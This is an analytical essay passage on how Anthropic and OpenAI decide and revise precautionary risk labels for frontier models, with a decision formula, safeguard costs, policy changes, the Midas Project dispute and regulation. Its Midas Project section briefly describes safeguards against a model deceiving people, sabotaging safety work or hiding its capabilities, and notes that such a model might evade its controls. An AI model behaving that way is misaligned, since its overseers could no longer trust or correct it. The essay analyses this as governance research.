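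He was complaining about Anthropic's position on AI legislation, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

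Applying the charge to the label on Claude Opus 4 takes a small further step. Customers who hear that a model might help someone build a weapon also learn that it is powerful, and the warning supports the case for regulation. Anthropic has said openly that its thresholds were meant partly to influence others. When a model reached one, Anthropic planned to use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.

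However, a company that sincerely believed in the danger would lobby too, so the lobbying doesn't reveal the company's motive. A precautionary label is also a weak lobbying tool. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made for a "weak external case" for industry-wide action. A company willing to exaggerate for political effect would have done better to announce that it had demonstrated the danger, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made that claim about biology.

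### The charge that companies label too late

Other critics think the companies are not cautious enough. On the AI Lab Watch blog, for example, one critic asked why o3 did not already count as giving meaningful help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. It also criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

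The best evidence of a motive to delay a designation comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. One was that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required very costly protections or even a pause in development. This admission is more convincing than an accusation from a rival would be, although it also helped Anthropic justify looser rules.

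Despite the incentive, both companies applied their first biology labels, though they could afford the protections those labels required. OpenAI also rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 despite the incentive. That rating is the best counterexample to the charge, because OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it made that decision.

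### What a costly label can prove

In economics, a costly signal is an action that is credible because it wouldn't be worth the expense to someone who lacked the quality being signaled. High-risk designations fit this idea imperfectly, because classifiers cost about the same to run on a harmless model as on a dangerous one. The expense alone shows only that the company expected to gain something by paying, not whether the model is dangerous.

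The earlier decision rule can be extended to include both charges. Let A be what the company gains from the label itself, such as publicity or political influence, and D what it loses beyond the cost of the protections, such as customers or a delayed release. C is still the cost of the protections, L the harm from an unprotected dangerous model and r the share of that harm they prevent. The company will then apply the label when the probability of danger is above

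p* = (C + D − A)/(rL)

With the earlier values (C = 1, L = 100 and r = 0.5) and no side effects, p* is 2%. If publicity is worth 0.5, p* falls to 1%. If publicity is worth 1, the company gains by labelling every model, so the label gives no information about danger. If the label instead costs the company an extra 4 in lost business, p* rises to 10%, and the company will not label some models it would otherwise have protected.

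Critics who complain of advertising think a company gains a lot from the publicity of a high-risk label, and those who complain of delay think it loses a lot from the restrictions that follow. Both could be right about different thresholds. Companies probably lost little from the first biology labels, so an over-cautious label was the more likely error there. At ASL-4 or Critical, a company might have to stop work on its best model, so the more likely error is a missing label.

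Publicity could explain the 2025 labels only if its value to the companies, with little or no help from other benefits, exceeded the cost of the protections. That seems unlikely, because most of the publicity was available without the labels. OpenAI had already warned in June 2025 that its coming models would reach High capability in biology, and the warning got press coverage. The label a month later added costs and perhaps some credibility. This suggests that OpenAI was sincere, though it could still have been wrong about the risk.

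Some facts fit either explanation. Anthropic labelled Opus 4 but not the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, as the test results suggested, but a company using the label as advertising would also have reserved it for its flagship. OpenAI found that its open-weight model, gpt-oss, was below High, and its own rules allowed it to publish the weights only with that finding. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and readers have to rely on the experiment and METR's review of its design.

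### What the safeguards cost, then and now

Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that a research version of the company's classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 they reported that a redesigned system added about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The 2025 figures probably overstate the computing and refusals that ASL-3 added at launch, because Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones it had tested.

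If C included only computing, a fall from 23.7% to 1% would lower p* in the example from 2% to less than 0.1%. p* actually falls less because C also includes staff time, outside testing and blocked research, but a biology designation in late 2026 is still weaker evidence of danger than one in May 2025. The smaller burden of protections also makes the charge of advertising harder to dismiss, because less benefit from publicity is needed to outweigh that burden.

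The average refusal rate can also be low even when one group of users is refused often. If one request in 1,000 comes from a biologist doing legitimate work, a filter that wrongly blocked half of those requests and nothing else would have an overall rate of 0.05%. Biologists can be affected much more than the average suggests, as they were in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked.

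The burden of newer labels has not fallen in the same way. When OpenAI first labelled a model High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, it held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. It also limited the most sensitive uses to vetted security professionals, Fortune reported. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was adding internal monitoring that used about 20% extra computing. That figure is for monitoring during development, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures for classifiers on a released product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and the early results from Astra. A company that accepts these restrictions and the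 extra computing probably takes the danger seriously.

### Would the same model get the same label under different rules?

| Date | Change | Same model, same label? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced preset tests with a duty to show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Not always; doubt became a sufficient reason |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below | Yes, but the label became easier to apply |
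| April 2025 | OpenAI reduced its risk levels to High and Critical | Probably for High; "Medium" disappeared |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Yes, with a weaker promise attached |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry | Probably for the first biology threshold; perhaps not for the next |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

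#### Anthropic before the Opus 4 label

The October 2024 rule change made Anthropic's precautionary designation possible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict compared with the real threshold. Under the 2023 rules, a model that exceeded no preset mark would have needed no new protections, even if its testers were uneasy. Opus 4 exceeded one rule-in mark on its best of five attempts, so its status under those rules would have depended on which tests and scores the company had chosen.

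In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic had recorded dropping the promise in its policy on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Keeping the old promise would have given the company a reason to delay the ASL-3 label, but would not have changed the test results.

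The most awkward change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excludes sophisticated insiders who are not working for a state. Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model.

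That argument is reasonable for the first stolen copy, but a thief could pass the weights on to many others. Criminals also often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so excluding well-placed employees may weaken protection against the outside groups that the standard still covers. Anthropic's changelog did not say how many employees the exclusion affected or whether the company's controls would have met the older wording. Given the timing, it is possible that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet it. The change did not affect the capability finding for Opus 4, but an ASL-3 label under the older rule would have committed Anthropic to stronger security.

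#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped committing itself to everything it thought the industry should do. It now lists the protections it will apply whatever its competitors do, alongside stricter recommendations that it will follow only under certain conditions. Its main reason is that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

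Williams and Freund note that the new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. They were critical at first but came to view the change more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The old policy was less binding than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

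Opus 4 would probably still get ASL-3 protections under the changed rules. The first threshold has nearly the same wording, except that it no longer includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 was about biology. But the company now has to explain in a regular Risk Report whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and it no longer has an explicit rule that doubt counts as crossing. An identical model could therefore get the same protections but a different judgment about whether it crossed the threshold.

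The rewrite could matter most at the next threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a model qualified if it could substantially uplift moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but under the wording in force since May 2026, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model that greatly speeds up a team of specialists but cannot replace a missing one could meet the 2025 criterion and not the current one.

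Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the new threshold with some doubt in June 2026, may be such a model. Under the 2025 rules, that much doubt might have required ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had never fully defined. The comparison is inexact because the two thresholds describe different attackers. Still, Mythos 5 has no label partly because of the rules, so the missing label does not show that capability had levelled off.

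#### OpenAI's revisions

Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated above "medium" risk. That rating took safeguards into account, so the new rule, which allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards, is less of a reversal than it sounds. Given OpenAI's warning in February 2025, ChatGPT Agent would probably have been rated High before safeguards under either set of rules. But the new rules have no Medium level, which could mislead someone comparing the two periods. OpenAI rated deep research as Medium in February and gave o3, which was no less capable, no biology label in April.

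The revision also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune reported criticism of the clause. The obvious worry is that each company could use another's carelessness to justify its own.

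The clause concerns what a label requires, so it shouldn't change which models get one. Under it, two High models could have different protections, so anyone comparing them would need to check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The announcement came eleven days after the company said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and two weeks before it confirmed the rating. It is reasonable to revise a plan once the situation it was written for has arrived, but a company that does so while judging a model under the plan can also remove consequences it dislikes. Outsiders should therefore compare the test results from before and after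 the revision, not just the labels.

### The Midas Project dispute

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model is High in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety work or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

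OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had stated this interpretation in the model's system card.

The framework partly supports both sides. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cybersecurity model, without mentioning autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. The Midas Project's is the more natural reading of the requirement itself, but OpenAI's fits the requirement's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less able to evade its controls. The requirement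 also concerns OpenAI's own large-scale use, so releasing the model to customers would not by itself be a breach.

Fortune reported an allegation and a denial, but no ruling by a regulator or court. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a precautionary label can create a legal risk. If OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.3-Codex was just below High, the Midas Project would have had no such complaint. This legal risk raises D in the formula, which gives companies a reason to label fewer models or write vaguer rules.

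### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally, and the law forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

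The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For the most capable models, companies that sign it agree to define risk levels in advance, allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

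Companies, not California or the EU, decide whether a model is High or ASL-3. California's SB 53 mostly makes a company's own promises legally binding, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The EU code goes further and calls for a safety margin and outside evaluation, but the company still makes the first judgement.

Both companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies relevant parts of its approach to legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and handles statutory duties in a compliance framework. This separation may make it harder to bring complaints like the Midas Project's, because a company can put its more ambitious promises in the document that the law does not enforce.

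### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare a company's published rules with its published account of a model, as the Midas Project did for its complaint. Outsiders can also test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. Checking the capability finding is much harder, because it requires a version of the model without safeguards and, for biology, test questions that the company may consider too dangerous to publish. SecureBio had a version of ChatGPT Agent without safeguards, but OpenAI decided what SecureBio received and for how long.

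Anthropic's current policy gives outside reviewers more access, but only under narrow conditions. A reviewer would see a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, have 30 days to comment, and be free to publish disagreements that leave out confidential details. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. A review is compulsory only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A decision about biological weapons does not by itself require a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one of any report. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

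Outsiders may not even know who grades a model's risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

An outside reviewer with full access could settle some of the questions the 2025 labels left open. For Opus 4, the reviewer could check the unpublished threat analysis behind the 2.8-fold limit and whether executives chose ASL-3 before or after the test results came in. For ChatGPT Agent, the most useful records would be the preset scores and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for treating the agent differently from o3.
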